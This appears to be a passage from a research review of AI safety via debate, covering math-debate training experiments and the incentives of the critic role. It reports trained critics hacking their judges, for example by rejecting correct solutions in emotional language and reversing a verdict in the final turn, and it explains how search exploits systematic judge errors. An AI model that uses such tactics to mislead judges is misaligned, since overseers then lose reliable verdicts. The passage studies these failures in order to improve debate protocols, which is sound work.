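The critic's incentives help explain the bluffing. Let a be the share of solutions that are correct, q the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects, and m the share of correct solutions that it rejects. The critic's win rate is

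w = (1 − a)q + am

Any critic can raise q, but only a dishonest one can raise m. Each point of m is worth a/(1 − a) times as much as a point of q.

| Share of solutions that are correct | Value of a point of m compared with a point of q |
|---|---|
| 50% | Equal |
| 75% | 3 times as much |
| 90% | 9 times as much |

When the solver is right 75% of the time, which is close to its peak accuracy, an honest critic could win at most a quarter of debates. As the solver improves, the critic has to argue the false side more often and has more to gain from arguing it well. QuALITY debates avoid this problem because each debater defends the wrong answer half the time. That may be one reason training on QuALITY produced more evidence and less bluffing.

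A second mathematics experiment fits this explanation. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained Qwen3-30B as both solver and critic. The judge was either the smaller Llama 3.1 8B or an untrained copy of Qwen3-30B. Solutions became more accurate in every condition. With the Llama judge, final accuracy was between the results for training without a critic and training with an answer key.

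In the four-turn version, where the critic spoke last, the Llama judge's verdicts worsened sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first critique, then wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The Qwen judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but more gradually.

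Solutions kept improving even though the judge was likely to reject them, presumably because a better solution was still slightly more likely to be accepted. A developer who only needs good solutions could tolerate these rejections, but someone relying on the judge's verdicts could not.

Wells and colleagues blame the critic's last word and the lack of reward for honest criticism. They suggest simultaneous closing statements, or penalising the critic when the solver exposes a false critique. The DeepMind team points to the easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training. In the formula above, this means a is close to 1 from the start, where misleading the judge is most advantageous. The results come from a single random seed, but the critics learned nearly the same thing in both experiments.

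### Errors that training can find

A debater trained to win can learn to exploit a judge's predictable mistakes, whereas random mistakes hinder both sides. Carro and colleagues cite *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) as showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. The formal protocols are also vulnerable to such errors.

More search makes such errors worse. Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of accepting any given false argument, independently of the others, and gives the same verdict each time it sees that argument. A debater that presents one argument succeeds 5% of the time. A debater that can search 20 arguments for one the judge accepts succeeds 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20), and with 50 arguments it succeeds 92% of the time. Training has a similar effect because it tries many arguments and keeps those that win.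 A judge's accuracy against untrained debaters can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy against trained ones.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiments. Their debaters defended fixed statements, so the results show how judges do on average, whereas Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst case crucial. The mixed panels that Carro and colleagues tested give some support to the proposed remedy, a diverse jury, but nobody had trained the debaters against those panels.

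Human judges also make systematic errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined the reasons people gave for their verdicts in debates about stories. Those who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, though the sample was small and some stories were harder than others. If the pattern holds, debaters trained against human judges would do the most damage where there is little concrete evidence to cite.

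### How equal models become unequal debaters

In both mathematics experiments, the solver and critic share the same weights, so by the usual definition there is no debater gap. But a model can still become better at attacking solutions than at defending them, or the reverse. The table uses the Elo model to show how this affects the judge, assuming a truth advantage of 200 points, as in the earlier examples.

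| Which role training has favoured | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24% | 24% |
| Critic, by 200 points | 50% | 9% |
| Solver, by 200 points | 9% | 50% |

The false side wins more often when a stronger critic attacks a correct solution or a stronger solver defends a wrong one. The second row resembles the result Wells and colleagues got, and the third resembles one-turn training, where the solver faced no critic. Overall accuracy can hide the problem. If 75% of solutions are correct, the judge is right 81% of the time in the third row, compared with 76% in the first, even though it accepts half of the wrong solutions in the third.

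The DeepMind team saw signs that the roles develop at different speeds. They matched solvers and critics from slightly different points in training, and found that the critic stopped clearly improving after about 25% of training and the solver after about 40%. The self-play win rate could not have shown this, because it may stay steady while both roles are changing.

In another test, the team froze the solver and trained the critic with an answer key. The critic quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or too erratically, for the critic to learn from. In either case, a debater that knows the truth and has a strong incentive to argue for it can still struggle to learn how to persuade the judge.

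Researchers disagree about what happens when only the solver improves. The DeepMind team tried critics that did not train, and got results similar to or worse than having no critic. They concluded that the critic has to improve alongside the solver. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that improving the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both on code, logic puzzles and formal mathematics. They also found that more rounds made judges harder to exploit.

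The difference may come from how much the solver could improve relative to the critic. Gould and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, while the DeepMind solver trained for many steps and could learn tactics that a fixed critic had not encountered. A weak critic might therefore be adequate at first but fail once the solver has trained for longer.
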